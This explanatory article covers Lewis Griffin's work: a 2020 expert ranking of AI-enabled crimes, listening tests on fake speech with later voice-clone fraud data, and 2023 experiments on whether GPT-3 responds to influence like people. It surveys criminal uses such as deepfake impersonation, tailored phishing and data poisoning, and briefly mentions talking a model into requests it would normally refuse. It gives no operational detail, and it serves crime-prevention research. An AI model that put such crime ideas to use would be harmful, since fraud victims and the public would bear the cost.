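# Lewis Griffin on AI-enabled crime, deepfakes and the persuadability of language models

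## The 2020 ranking of AI-enabled crimes

Lewis Griffin is a professor of computer science at University College London (UCL). His background is in computer vision, the part of AI that deals with images, which he has applied to security. This work includes a 2016 review of automated X-ray analysis for cargo, listed in the bibliography *Lewis D. Griffin*. Since 2019 he has also studied the misuse of AI. He and his colleagues have ranked the crimes that AI might make possible, tested whether people can recognise fake speech, and studied whether language models respond to influence as humans do. The ranking, published in 2020, placed fake audio and video at the top. The Dawes Centre for Future Crime at UCL funded it. The centre studies how technological, social or environmental change might create new opportunities for crime, according to Greatrix in *AI enabled future crime*, a post from UCL's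 Policy Impact Unit.

Future crime means a new crime, or a new way of committing an existing one, that people expect a developing technology to make possible. It is nearly always the latter. Hammocks, Bowers and colleagues (2026) argue in *The SUPA mechanisms of crime opportunity evolution*, a paper from the Dawes Centre, that wholly new types of crime very rarely appear. For example, thieves who relay the signal from a wireless car key are still stealing cars.

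A deepfake is audio, video or an image that someone has made or altered with machine learning to show something that nobody said or did. The word comes from the username of a Reddit user who released face-swapped videos, mostly of celebrities in pornography, in late 2017 (Raza, 2026, *The Deepfakes We Missed*). A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, and can then answer questions and hold conversations. LLMs matter more to Griffin's later work than to the ranking, though one came up at the workshop that produced it.

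### From news and fiction to a two-day workshop

Earlier studies had already surveyed the subject. Brundage and others (2018) looked up to five years ahead and called for policymakers and technologists to work together more closely. King, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, searched five academic databases, taking their crime areas from the chapters of a standard English criminal-law handbook. They kept only acts that were plausible with existing technology, that required AI, and that domestic law already punished. They found such acts in five areas of crime, including market manipulation and fraud, but nothing significant in nine others, including money laundering and motor vehicle offences.

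Caldwell, Andrews, Tanay and Griffin, who published their results as *AI-enabled future crime* in the journal *Crime Science*, used much looser criteria for selecting threats. They collected examples from academic papers, news reports, fiction and popular culture, on the grounds that fiction is a fairly good indication of what people are anxious about. A threat did not have to be illegal already, because the exercise looked up to 15 years ahead and the team assumed that the law could adapt in that time. They sorted the examples by whether AI was the target of an attack (breaking into a phone that uses face recognition), a means of preventing crime (spotting fraudulent trades) or a means of committing it (blackmail with a deepfake), and gave the whole collection to the workshop's participants as a slide deck.

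The workshop took place over two days in February 2019. The organisers invited 31 delegates: 14 academics, 7 people from private companies and 10 from the public sector, including the Home Office, the National Crime Agency and the College of Policing. After a general briefing on AI, the delegates worked through four sessions on prediction, fake content, snooping and biometrics, and autonomous machines. In each session an organiser described possible crimes, and the delegates then rated them in six groups that mixed the three sectors. Groups could add crimes of their own.

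They rated every crime on four dimensions:

- Harm, to victims or to society, with terror counting as a harm.
- Criminal profit, meaning how far the offender achieves the aim. The aim could be money, but it could also be terror or a ruined reputation.
- Achievability, or how feasible the crime is, given the technology, data and engineering it needs.
- Defeatability, or how hard the crime is to prevent, detect or make unprofitable. The name is confusing, because a high score means hard to stop.

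The organisers told the groups to judge each criterion separately. When rating harm, delegates had to assume that the crime succeeded, so that doubts about whether it would work did not lower the rating.

The groups rated the crimes by q-sorting, which means ranking items by placing them in a bell-shaped grid, so that most fall in the middle and few at the extremes. Each group had one grid per dimension, with 16 squares in columns of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each crime went on a sticky note, and the group rearranged the notes as new crimes came up. People are good at picking out the worst and mildest items but bad at deciding whether the ninth is worse than the tenth, so q-sorting focuses the group's time on the extremes. However, every score is relative. A group that thought all 16 crimes were extremely harmful could not record this, because only one crime could go in the rightmost column.

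### The severity formula

After the workshop the authors scored the columns from −3 on the left to +3 on the right, merged crimes that were close to identical ("drone swarms" and "autonomous attack drones", for example) and averaged the scores across groups. They then standardised each dimension, so that the average crime sits at 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. To get from four numbers to one they used this formula:

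severity = min[achievability + defeatability, harm + profit]

The sum of achievability and defeatability represents how likely the crime is to succeed, and the sum of harm and profit represents how bad it would be if it did. Because the ranking uses the smaller of the two sums, a crime has to score high on both to rank as severe.

Two of the crimes that delegates discussed show how this works. "Market bombing" is a plot to crash a financial market with a pattern of automated trades. Delegates rated it high for harm and profit but low for achievability, because markets are extremely hard to simulate and large-scale trading is expensive. They considered an attack with a driverless vehicle highly achievable and harmful, moderately profitable and fairly easy to stop. The numbers below are illustrative, not the published ratings. They follow these descriptions, except for market bombing's defeatability,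 which is assumed.

| Illustrative ratings | Harm | Profit | Achievability | Defeatability | Harm + profit | Achievability + defeatability | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market bombing | +1.5 | +1.0 | −1.5 | +1.0 | +2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Driverless vehicle attack | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The market plot would be the worse of the two if it succeeded, but it scores below average. Simply adding the four ratings would have given it +2.0, well above average. The lower score is intended, because a catastrophe that nobody can bring about poses little threat as a crime.

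The driverless vehicle attack ranked among the six most serious crimes, even though it has well-known countermeasures. Barriers and traffic restrictions already stop vehicles with drivers, and delegates expected them to stop driverless ones too. Two features of the scoring help to explain the high rank. Within each sum, a high rating can make up for a low one, so the ease of attempting the attack cancels out the ease of blocking it. Using the lowest of the four ratings instead would give the attack a score of −0.5 rather than +1.0. The scoring also counts some harm twice. "Profit" covers any criminal aim, and a terrorist's aim is harm, so the same deaths raise both the harm and profit ratings.

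### What came out on top, and why

The authors grouped the results into high, medium and low concern. Six crimes made the high group:

- Audio/video impersonation, the use of deepfakes to pass as a particular person.
- Driverless vehicles as weapons. Attackers would no longer need to recruit drivers, and one person could direct several vehicles at once.
- Tailored phishing, where AI writes a deceptive message to suit each target and learns from the responses which wording works. Delegates put its harm only slightly above average but thought it profitable, easy and hard to stop.
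- Disrupting AI-controlled systems, such as those that run power or food logistics. Harm, profit and difficulty of defeat were all high. Achievability was lower, because attackers would usually need inside knowledge.
- Large-scale blackmail, in which software combs through personal data for many people's weak points at once. Profit was high and harm average.
- AI-authored fake news, which scored above average on everything except profit.

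Impersonation scored high on all four dimensions, so it would probably stay near the top under most other sensible ways of combining the ratings. The five crimes below it on this list each have at least one middling or weak rating that a higher rating in the same sum offsets, so their places may depend more on how the ratings are combined.

Impersonation exploits people's trust in what they see and hear. By 2019 software could already produce a convincing imitation of someone reading a fixed script, and the authors expected live, interactive imitation to follow. Delegates imagined a fraudster posing on a video call as the child of elderly parents to ask them for money, a caller talking their way into a secure system, and fake footage of a politician behaving badly. Greatrix mentions that criminals in Mexico had carried out the video-call fraud using actors instead of AI. Profit was the lowest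 of impersonation's four ratings, because the easiest victims are individuals rather than institutions and nobody could be sure what a fake aimed at a whole society would achieve.

The crime looked hard to defeat. Researchers had had some success with software that spots fakes, but the authors thought this might not last, and fake material can travel by too many routes for anyone to police. Perhaps the only effective defence would be for people to stop believing recordings, which the authors argued is a harm in itself. Once even a small share of footage is convincingly fake, a guilty person can dismiss genuine footage as fake, and courts, police and news organisations lose a kind of evidence that they depend on.

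The argument is good, but it holds only if detection fails and people respond with blanket distrust rather than by checking, for example by ringing their daughter back on her usual number. The workshop could establish that informed people found both conditions plausible in 2019, but it could not test either.

The medium group contained eight crimes. Four involve hardware or direct attacks on computer systems: military robots in criminal hands, autonomous attack drones, learning-based cyberattacks, and poisoning the data that AI systems learn from. The group also included market bombing, "online eviction" (forcing someone off the internet services they depend on), and tricking face recognition, a subject on which Andrews, Tanay and Griffin had published. The remaining crime was "snake oil", the sale of bogus products labelled as AI, which is very achievable because it needs no working AI.

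The lowest-ranked crimes were the exploitation of biased algorithms, burglar bots that climb in through a letterbox, the evasion of AI detection, fake reviews, AI-assisted stalking and forgery. Forgery, meaning fake art or music sold under a false name, came last. Software of the time could imitate a painter's style on a screen, but that is far from producing a physical canvas that would fool an auction house, and the art trade has centuries of practice at catching fakes. The paper stresses that stalking does great damage, but delegates marked its harm down because it targets one person at a time and, in their view, cannot operate at scale.

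Those three groups add up to 20 crimes, the same number given in UCL's press release, *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020). The article's abstract and its account of the ratings both give 18 categories. Similar crimes may have been merged, but that is a guess. The difference doesn't affect which crimes ranked highest.

### How much weight the order can bear

The panel of 31 was small, and most of its members worked in Britain. The only delegates the authors place elsewhere were three from Polish companies. *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index* drew on a survey of 92 experts, but its authors still called that number relatively small and regretted how few came from Africa and South America. They also pointed out that a small panel can be a strength if everyone on it is a leading specialist. That defence is weaker here because, although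 UCL described the delegates as having expertise in AI, the organisers had invited them for their interest and expertise in the broader theme of AI and crime, and opened with a briefing on what AI is.

The effective sample is smaller still, because each group gave one joint answer, leaving at most six ratings per crime on each dimension. The number may often be lower, because the grid had only 16 squares and no group could have placed all 18 crimes without putting more than one in a square. Griffin and his co-authors said they had too little data to analyse how the groups differed. They reported averages and used the spread between groups as a rough sign of consistency.

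In June 2019 the Dawes Centre brought together 27 experts on cryptocurrency fraud for a related exercise and asked about the same four qualities. *Cryptocurrencies and future financial crime* (Trozze, Kamps and colleagues, 2022) describes how participants answered individually on their phones, on a scale from 1 to 7, and also recorded how certain they were. They felt surest about pump-and-dump schemes (talking up a coin in order to sell it) and ransomware, and they considered pump-and-dump among the most profitable frauds and also the least harmful. Individual polling had drawbacks, since participants could watch the results come in and it left out the discussion in which a police officer can correct an academic. But it recorded doubt, whereas the q-sorting grids have no place for "we don't really know", which was probably the honest answer for something like military robots.

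The categories also differ greatly in breadth. A burglar bot is one gadget with one use, while audio/video impersonation covers everything from a phone scam to an attempt to swing an election. A group rating impersonation could think of the election when judging harm and the phone scam when judging achievability, producing a combination of ratings that fits no single crime. Some of impersonation's lead may therefore come from the breadth of its category. The authors acknowledged that the crimes varied in scale and specificity, and thought that the coarse grid softened the problem. The grid would help with fine distinctions, but it wouldn't prevent a group from mixing different crimes in one rating.

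During the workshop, news broke that OpenAI thought its new text generator, an early LLM called GPT-2, might be too dangerous to release. The authors cite the story in support of the high achievability score for AI-authored fake news. They also concede that worries at the time about election interference and disinformation shaped the ratings, and that some of these might prove "transient or parochial". They caution that the results are speculative, that the dimensions were open to different readings, that "profit" and "harm" mean different things for terrorism and embezzlement, and that the weighting in the severity formula is only broadly indicative. Nobody kept a systematic record of the discussions, so the article's account of what delegates thought relies on the organisers' impressions.

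The exercise is still useful, and the Dawes Centre has kept the format. techUK's *social robotics and crime sandpit event* advertised another two-day gathering for December 2024. But the ranking is best read as a list of what a well-placed British group found worrying in early 2019, with more confidence in the broad bands than in the order within them. For deciding where money should go, *AI-enabled future crime* offers a separate chart instead of the ranking. It plots harm against difficulty of defeat, and the paper suggests starting with crimes that are very harmful but relatively easy to stop. By the delegates' ratings, driverless vehicles as weapons fit that description far better than deepfakes.

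The most consequential choice was probably the preference for harms that scale. The paper notes that delegates tended to rate severe harm to one person below lesser or vaguer harm to many. This preference has some merit, since a technique that one offender can use on a million people deserves early attention. But a crime with one victim at a time can still become very common if the tools get cheap enough for a great many offenders to use them. The paper's three impersonation scenarios concern money, access and politics. None involves sexual imagery, the context in which the word "deepfake" originated. Raza now counts fake intimate images made by someone the victim knows as the largest deepfake harm since 2022 by number of victims.

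## Fake speech, and how the crime forecast has fared

The 2020 ranking put impersonation first partly because people tend to believe what they hear, but the workshop could not test how easily a fake voice would fool them. Griffin and three UCL colleagues later tested this in *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), playing genuine and synthetic speech to 529 people and asking them to pick out the fakes. Listeners who heard one clip at a time caught 73% of the fakes but also called 32% of the genuine clips fake. The paper's abstract leaves out the second figure, which matters at least as much in everyday life.

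### How the listening test worked

The genuine clips came from two public collections, one in English and one in Mandarin, each with a single woman reading generic sentences. The researchers made the fakes with VITS, a freely available text-to-speech model, using versions trained on the same two voices. They chose 50 sentences that were not in the training data, because the model might have reproduced those it was trained on almost perfectly, and used each sentence as both a genuine clip and a fake. The clips lasted 2 to 11 seconds and the listeners didn't know the speaker, so they had to judge mostly by sound.

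Of the 529 listeners, 281 took the test in English and 248 in Mandarin. About half heard 20 clips one at a time and judged whether each was real or fake. The others heard 20 pairs, each with a real and a fake version of the same sentence, and chose the fake. Everyone could replay the clips. They rated their confidence and explained their choices, but did not find out whether their answers were right. About half of all listeners also had brief training beforehand, in which they heard five clips they knew were fake.

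Listeners who heard a genuine and a fake clip of the same words identified the fake 86% of the time. Having both clips clearly helps, but someone answering the phone won't have a genuine recording of the caller saying the same words. The language spoken made no significant difference. Training added only about 4 percentage points, on a score that penalised confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. Replaying clips and taking longer made no practical difference, and listeners were no better at the twentieth question than at the first.

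The reasons people gave help explain this. They mentioned pauses, intonation, pronunciation, speed, and whether the voice sounded natural or robotic. English speakers talked more about breathing, and Mandarin speakers more about rhythm and fluency. But people gave the same kinds of reason whether they were right or wrong, so a pause could help them spot a fake or make them mistake a real voice for one.

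### What happens when fakes are rare

About half of the clips in the single-clip task were fake. Real life is very different, and this changes what a listener's suspicion is worth. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 phone calls use a fake voice, and that people judge them as accurately as these listeners did:

- Of the 100 fake calls, they catch 73 and miss 27.
- Of the 9,900 genuine calls, they wrongly flag 32.2%, or about 3,190.
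- Of the 3,263 calls that they flag, 73 are really fake, or about one in 45.

Nearly 98% of the alarms are therefore false. If only one call in 1,000 is fake, about one alarm in 440 is correct. In general, a listener's suspicion multiplies the odds that a call is fake by about 2.3 (73 divided by 32.2), which is too little to make a fake likely when fakes are rare.

That many false alarms would be intolerable. People who don't expect fakes would presumably raise far fewer, but they would also miss more fakes. The delegates in 2019 had worried that people might have to stop believing recordings, and the example shows how many genuine recordings they would then reject.

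### Single listeners, crowds and machines

Mai and colleagues also used AUROC to compare people with software. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine clip. Guessing gives 50% and perfect judgement gives 100%.

Untrained listeners scored 74% and trained ones 76%. Detectors trained on the same speakers and synthesiser as the test clips scored 100%. Detectors trained on other recordings scored 25%, far worse than guessing, because they kept marking genuine clips as fake. The researchers tested only one design of detector, so the result shows what can happen outside the training conditions but may not hold for all such software.

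Averaging many listeners' scores for each clip raised the human result to between 94% and 96%, since individual mistakes partly cancel out. This could help fact-checkers with a recording that is circulating online, but not a person alone on the phone.

The test probably overstated people's ability to detect fakes in some ways, because listeners knew that some clips were fake and VITS was already behind the best synthesisers of the time. But it also removed most of what people rely on in a real call. They might know the caller's voice, ask a question that only the real person could answer, or notice that the request is odd. They can also hang up and ring back on a number they trust, which works however good the fake is. The researchers concluded that trying to improve human detection is unrealistic. Their evidence supports this for detection by ear, but they did not test whether people can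 learn to check who is calling.

When the study came out, Griffin urged governments and organisations to prepare strategies against abuse of these tools, and said people should recognise the benefits too. For example, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) point out in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* that people who have lost the ability to speak can use a synthetic copy of their own voice.

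### Newer voices, newer detectors

Later studies have used much better fakes. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, a commercial service. Lavan and colleagues used the same service to clone 40 voices. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged speech from 138 systems, old and new. Müller works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices.

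| Study | Fake voices | Fakes recognised | Genuine clips recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues | VITS imitations of two speakers | 73% | 68% |
| Barrington and colleagues | ElevenLabs clones of 220 speakers | 61% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test of clones | ElevenLabs clones of 40 speakers | 42% | 62% |
| Müller and Choong | 138 systems | 71% | 64% |

The 71% in the last row covers a wide range. Players caught about 75% of the fakes from one older family of systems but only 61% of those from commercial services, which are the easiest for a fraudster to buy. In the test by Lavan and colleagues, listeners could not reliably tell clones from real people. So the 73% found in 2023 is probably too high for a good clone made today.

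Müller and Choong point instead to the genuine clips. Players recognised 72.7% of them in a similar game in 2021 but only 64.1% in 2026, while their success with fakes barely changed. They argue that people increasingly distrust real speech. That would fit the fear of the 2019 delegates, but a simpler explanation is that the 2026 game included much better fakes, and people doubt real voices more when the fakes in the test are good. Lavan and colleagues found that listeners accepted 81% of a set of real voices when the fakes alongside them were fairly obvious, but only 62% of the same recordings when the fakes were clones. Some of the genuine clips in the 2026 game also came from collections that didn't exist in 2021. The drop may therefore be weak evidence about trust outside the game.

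A fraudster usually has to sound like a particular person, not just sound human. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners took a voice clone and its original for the same speaker about 80% of the time. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) tested clones of 100 public figures and found a lower rate, 59%. But their listeners matched two real recordings of the same person only 69% of the time, so the clones did nearly as well as a second real recording.

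There is little evidence on whether knowing a speaker helps people detect a clone of their voice, and it is not very reassuring. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, review 12 listening studies, including one in which people recognised a clone of a professor they knew as fake only 37% of the time. In their own experiment, with 30 people and cloned voices of newsreaders, a light memory task did not generally make listeners less accurate.

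Only one of these recent experiments used scam scripts. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, had people and AI voices read the same openings of fraudulent calls, including "uh" and "um". Listeners were right 37.5% of the time, worse than a coin toss. This result is weak evidence because there were only 22 listeners and the AI voices didn't imitate specific people.

Detection software has improved, but its accuracy still depends heavily on the recordings it is given. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated in 2024. Open-source detectors scored 48% lower on the audio than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but fell short of human forensic analysts, who have far more skill and time than someone taking a call. In *DetectZoo* (2026), detectors were nearly perfect on a 2019 benchmark and clearly worse on another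 dataset, but the best model had an error rate of only 1.2% on a collection of naturalistic recordings.

Even that model's warnings would be mostly false when fakes are rare. At a 1.2% error rate in both directions, it would catch 99 of the 100 fake calls in the example above and wrongly flag 119 genuine ones. That is far fewer than 3,190 false alarms, and its warnings would be reliable enough to prompt a call-back but not to justify blocking calls automatically. Most detection methods also can't yet work while a call is in progress, according to Barrington and colleagues.

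### Voice and video fraud since the forecast

The forecast runs to the mid-2030s, so only about half of its period has passed by December 2026. Real cases already resemble every use of impersonation that delegates imagined.

Fraudsters have used fake voices to ask for money. Mai and colleagues cite a British firm whose chief executive transferred €220,000 in 2019 after hearing an imitation of his manager. Müller and Choong mention a theft of $25 million through a deepfaked video call. In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters got a call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The consultant behind the calls was fined $6 million, and the company that transmitted them was fined $1 million. Barrington and colleagues report that the man who made the audio received $150 and used a service that costs as little as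 $5 a month. These low prices support the delegates' earlier rating of impersonation as highly achievable.

Cases like these show that the crime happens, but not how common it is. The best official figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the centre received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses.

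Most of that money has no clear link to fake voices. Investment scams account for $632 million, and they include AI-written chats and fake profiles as well as videos of celebrities. Email fraud against businesses, which sometimes involves a cloned voice, accounts for $30 million. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to calls that imitate a relative in distress, the crime closest to the delegates' example of elderly parents. Job scams that involved AI cost almost $13 million. In some of these, job applicants disguise their voices in online interviews. The FBI thinks they generally want access to private computer networks, much like the delegates' caller who talks their way into a secure system.

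These figures measure what victims reported and believed. Many people never report a fraud, and the FBI warns that many don't realise AI was involved. Others may blame AI for a call that a human made. There are also no earlier figures to show a trend, as the bureau's tables for victims aged 60 and over mark AI as a category not recorded in 2023 or 2024. The forecast was right that criminals would use impersonation in these ways. It is much less clear whether impersonation deserved first place, since the losses tied specifically to fake voices are so far a tiny part of online fraud.

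### Fake news, phishing and cyberattacks

The forecast has had mixed results for other crimes on the list. AI-authored fake news, ranked high, exists but still relies on older methods. In October 2026 OpenAI described Russian and Iranian campaigns that had used ChatGPT, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators faked leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, and some of their claims drew official denials. The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles under the names of invented journalists, but their AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention. Tailored phishing, also ranked high, is harder to judge, because victims can rarely tell who or what wrote a message. Only 803 of the 191,561 phishing and spoofing complaints to the FBI in 2025 mentioned AI. But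 the bureau describes investment scammers who use AI to hold thousands of conversations that look different to each target, which is close to what delegates had in mind. Learning-based cyberattacks ranked only medium, which now looks too low. More than 100,000 software flaws were publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. Many of these flaws came to light because defenders were looking for them, and attackers exploit only about 1.4%. But that share has held steady while the total has more than doubled, which suggests that the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled as well.

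### The crime that was missing from the list

The 2020 article never named sexual deepfakes, and none of its categories covered fake sexual images of real people, although the first deepfakes were of this kind. It did mention blackmail with deepfake video and "sextortion" emails from people who pretend to have compromising footage, and it listed sexual gratification among the motives for crime.

Raza judges that fake intimate images made by someone the victim knows have become the largest deepfake harm by number of victims. This is plausible, but good counts are scarce, and fraud statistics show this harm especially poorly. Among the 2025 complaints that mentioned AI, the FBI recorded 763 of harassment or stalking and 214 that involved crimes against children. Losses in those 214 cases totalled $9,866, less than a single victim of an investment scam often loses. The bureau doesn't say how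 many of them involved synthetic sexual images. It also received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion and referred over 5,700 that involved minors to the US centre for missing and exploited children, again without saying how often the offender had used AI. The true numbers could be far higher, because a teenager whose classmate has faked a nude picture of her has little reason to contact a centre for internet fraud.

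This is relevant to the delegates' decision to give harm to individuals a lower rating. The total harm from a crime is roughly the harm to each victim, times the number of victims per offender, times the number of offenders. Delegates focused on the number of victims per offender, but 10,000 people who each make a fake of one acquaintance produce as many victims as one fraudster who deceives 10,000. The harm to each person faked may also be much worse than a lost payment.

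Better detection would not solve the problem either, because a fake sexual image can humiliate a person even if everyone knows it is fake, while voice fraud works only if someone is deceived. Defences against these images have to act earlier, on the tools that make them and the sites that spread them.

Sexual deepfakes might have ranked high in 2019 if someone had written them on a sticky note. The software already existed, the images were hard to suppress, and a high rating for profit, which included aims such as humiliation, could have offset a low one for harm. But this is far from certain, because stalking finished near the bottom under the same rules. The article's list of the delegates' fields doesn't include support for victims of abuse, and people who do that work might well have written that note.

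## Testing whether language models are influenced as people are

A fraudster with a convincing fake voice still needs a message that changes what the victim believes. Psychologists study how beliefs change by running experiments on people, which are slow, expensive and limited by ethics rules. In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) proposed that an LLM could stand in for people in some of this work, as mice do in drug research. They released the paper in March and presented a shorter version at a workshop in July under a bolder title, *Large language models respond to influence like humans* (2023).

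Mice can stand in for people in research because they share much of our biology. LLMs share none of it, but they learn from text that people wrote, so the team thought it plausible that they could stand in for people too. Earlier researchers had already given models personality questionnaires, or had them answer political surveys as a voter of a given age, race and party. Those tests dealt with fixed views, and Griffin and his colleagues wanted to know whether a model's answers would also change as people's do when influenced.

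Persuadability is how far a person's or a model's answers change after exposure to a message meant to influence them. With language models, it is easy to confuse three questions:

- Does a model reproduce the way people respond to influence?
- Can someone influence the model itself, for example by talking it into a request it would normally refuse?
- Can the model influence people?

The answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A model might accurately predict how a gullible person would fill in a survey, yet answer correctly when it isn't asked to play a role. The 2023 experiments directly address the first question but barely touch the other two.

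### Repetition and belief

The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, even without new evidence. Psychologists first demonstrated it in 1977 and have confirmed it many times since. The usual explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

To test it, the team wrote 100 statements, such as "Death Metal is very popular in Finland" and "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches". Each participant rated 32 statements and then another 32, half of which were repeated from the first round. Each rating was on a six-point scale for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (from very sad to very cheerful). The team included the last three scales to check whether repetition raised ratings in general or only belief.

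The team recruited 1,000 people in the UK, who took about ten minutes each, and ran the same sequences on 1,000 simulated participants. To simulate them, the team prompted text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, to answer as a human subject would. The simulated participants had no names, ages or opinions, and differed only in the statements and scales they received. Because the model kept no memory between prompts, the second prompt began with the first-round statements and the ratings the model had given them.

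For each statement, the researchers compared the average rating from participants who were seeing it for the first time (r) with the average from those who had seen it before (r′). They fitted this line:

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

The midpoint of the scale is 3.5, so the offset is the boost for a statement that people find neither true nor false. The tilt shows how the boost changes for more or less believable statements. When the first rating had used a different scale, the offset for truth was 0.26 for people and 0.54 for GPT-3, and the tilt was −0.15 and −0.18. For a doubtful statement and a fairly believable one, this gives:

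| Truth rating when new | People, after exposure | GPT-3, after exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.49 | 2.81 |
| 5 | 5.04 | 5.27 |

Both people and GPT-3 rated statements as more truthful when they were repeated, and the increase was larger for doubtful statements. The overall increase was about twice as large for GPT-3, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Repetition did not significantly shift ratings on the other three scales for either people or GPT-3. The effect on truth ratings also disappeared for both when the first rating had been about truth.

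GPT-3's results matched people's on average, but not for particular statements. People gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 2.0, while GPT-3 gave it 6.0, the highest possible. The boost also varied much more between statements for GPT-3 than for people.

A more serious problem is that GPT-3 had access to its earlier ratings, while people had to rely on memory. The result for repeated truth ratings is therefore almost no evidence of similarity, because a model that copied its first answer would also show no change.

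Copying is a weaker explanation for the main effect because the earlier number was on another scale, although the model could still have drifted towards it. If the model gave 18% weight to the number it saw and 82% to its fresh judgement, this would produce the observed tilt of −0.18, provided the numbers were unrelated to how true the statements seemed. But to produce the offset of 0.54 as well, the numbers would have to average 6.5 on a scale that stops at 6. So this simple kind of copying doesn't fit the best estimates, although they are too uncertain to rule it out. GPT-3's tilts for sentiment and importance, both −0.19, are also some sign of drift. Their ranges exclude zero, though the researchers did not mark them as significant. Showing the model the earlier statements without their ratings would have been a cleaner test.

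### Populist news

The second experiment used populist framing, which presents news as a conflict between ordinary people and an out-group such as politicians or immigrants. Bos and others (2020) had shown 7,286 people in 15 countries one of four versions of an article predicting that people's money would soon buy less. One version was neutral, one blamed politicians, one blamed immigrants and one blamed both. Readers rated how much they agreed with the article (persuasion) and how willing they were to act on it, for example by sharing it (mobilisation).

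Griffin and colleagues turned this into a half-completed questionnaire. It listed a simulated participant's country, age, gender, education and politics, along with ratings of "relative deprivation", the feeling of being economically, socially and politically vulnerable. The article came next, and GPT-3 answered one final question with a number. The researchers had planned to match the size of the original study but reached their monthly query limit after 2,153 participants.

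They compared 12 effects. Four were absent in both people and GPT-3, and the table shows the other eight. "Extra effect" means the effect of blaming both groups minus the sum of the effects of blaming each one alone.

| Effect | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blaming politicians, on persuasion | +0.079 | +0.478 |
| Blaming immigrants, on persuasion | −0.118 | −0.927 |
| Blaming immigrants, on mobilisation | −0.243 | −1.090 |
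| Blaming politicians, on mobilisation | not significant | +0.463 |
| Extra effect of blaming both, on persuasion | not significant | +0.541 |
| Extra effect of blaming both, on mobilisation | not significant | +0.324 |
| Deprivation strengthening the effect of blaming politicians on mobilisation | +0.062 | not significant |
| Deprivation strengthening the effect of blaming immigrants on mobilisation | +0.086 | not significant |

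In the first three rows, GPT-3's results match those from people. The two matches about immigrants impressed the researchers most, because the theory used by Bos and others had predicted that blaming any out-group would rally readers. Blaming immigrants instead put human readers off, and GPT-3 reproduced this effect.

Blaming immigrants lowered persuasion in both people and GPT-3, but almost eight times as much in GPT-3. GPT-3's answers were also only about half as varied, so the gap is even wider when measured in standard deviations. The effect went from barely noticeable in people, at about 0.09 standard deviations, to very large in GPT-3, at about 1.3.

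Someone relying on the simulation alone would have reported six effects, three of which were not significant in the human data, and missed two that were. That is a poor record if the simulation is meant to replace the human study, though it could still help researchers choose which messages to test on people. Neither experiment used the model to predict a new result and then confirmed it in people, which would be a stronger demonstration.

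### Why a model might respond this way

Griffin and colleagues describe four kinds of explanation, more than one of which could be true:

- **Mechanistic:** the effect comes from how the network processes its input. A repeated statement might leave a trace in the network's activity, like the ease that people feel, which makes the label "true" more likely.
- **Meaning:** the effect comes from how people use words. If people often call familiar claims true, familiarity is part of what "true" means in practice.
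- **Parrot:** people's responses to influence left patterns in the training text, and the model reproduces them.
- **Accidental:** the model has learned a pattern that isn't really in the text.

The difference matters for anyone who wants to use language models as simulated participants. A model that only parrots human writing could be a useful stand-in wherever people have written enough about the relevant behaviour. If the match with human results is an accident, there is no reason to expect it in the next experiment. The two studies can't settle which explanation is right, because that would require examining the model's internals or its training text.

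Another possible explanation for the news results is that GPT-3's training data included the original study. Bos and others published it in 2020, and OpenAI trained the GPT-3.5 series, which includes text-davinci-003, on material from before the last quarter of 2021, according to its model index as quoted on the web page *GPT-3.5*. The surprising finding about immigrants could therefore have been in the training data. But the same article reported the deprivation effects, which GPT-3 did not reproduce, so recall is unlikely to fully explain the results. Recall is an even weaker explanation for the first experiment, because the team wrote the statements themselves.

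Training on human feedback is a stronger candidate. In this method, people compare a model's outputs, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Griffin and colleagues wrongly stated that text-davinci-003 had received no such training. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that OpenAI's model index lists it as trained by reinforcement learning on human comparisons. Scale, which helped supply the feedback, describes the model the same way in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*.

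The mistake affects how to read the most striking result. If the people giving feedback disliked answers that blamed immigrants, the model may have learned to reject such claims, whatever ordinary readers think of them. This could help explain the size of the effect. Bos and others suspected that some of their human participants had censored themselves, so the similar answers from people and the model may have had different causes. Running the same prompts on a version of the model trained without human feedback would have helped to test whether the feedback contributed to the effect.

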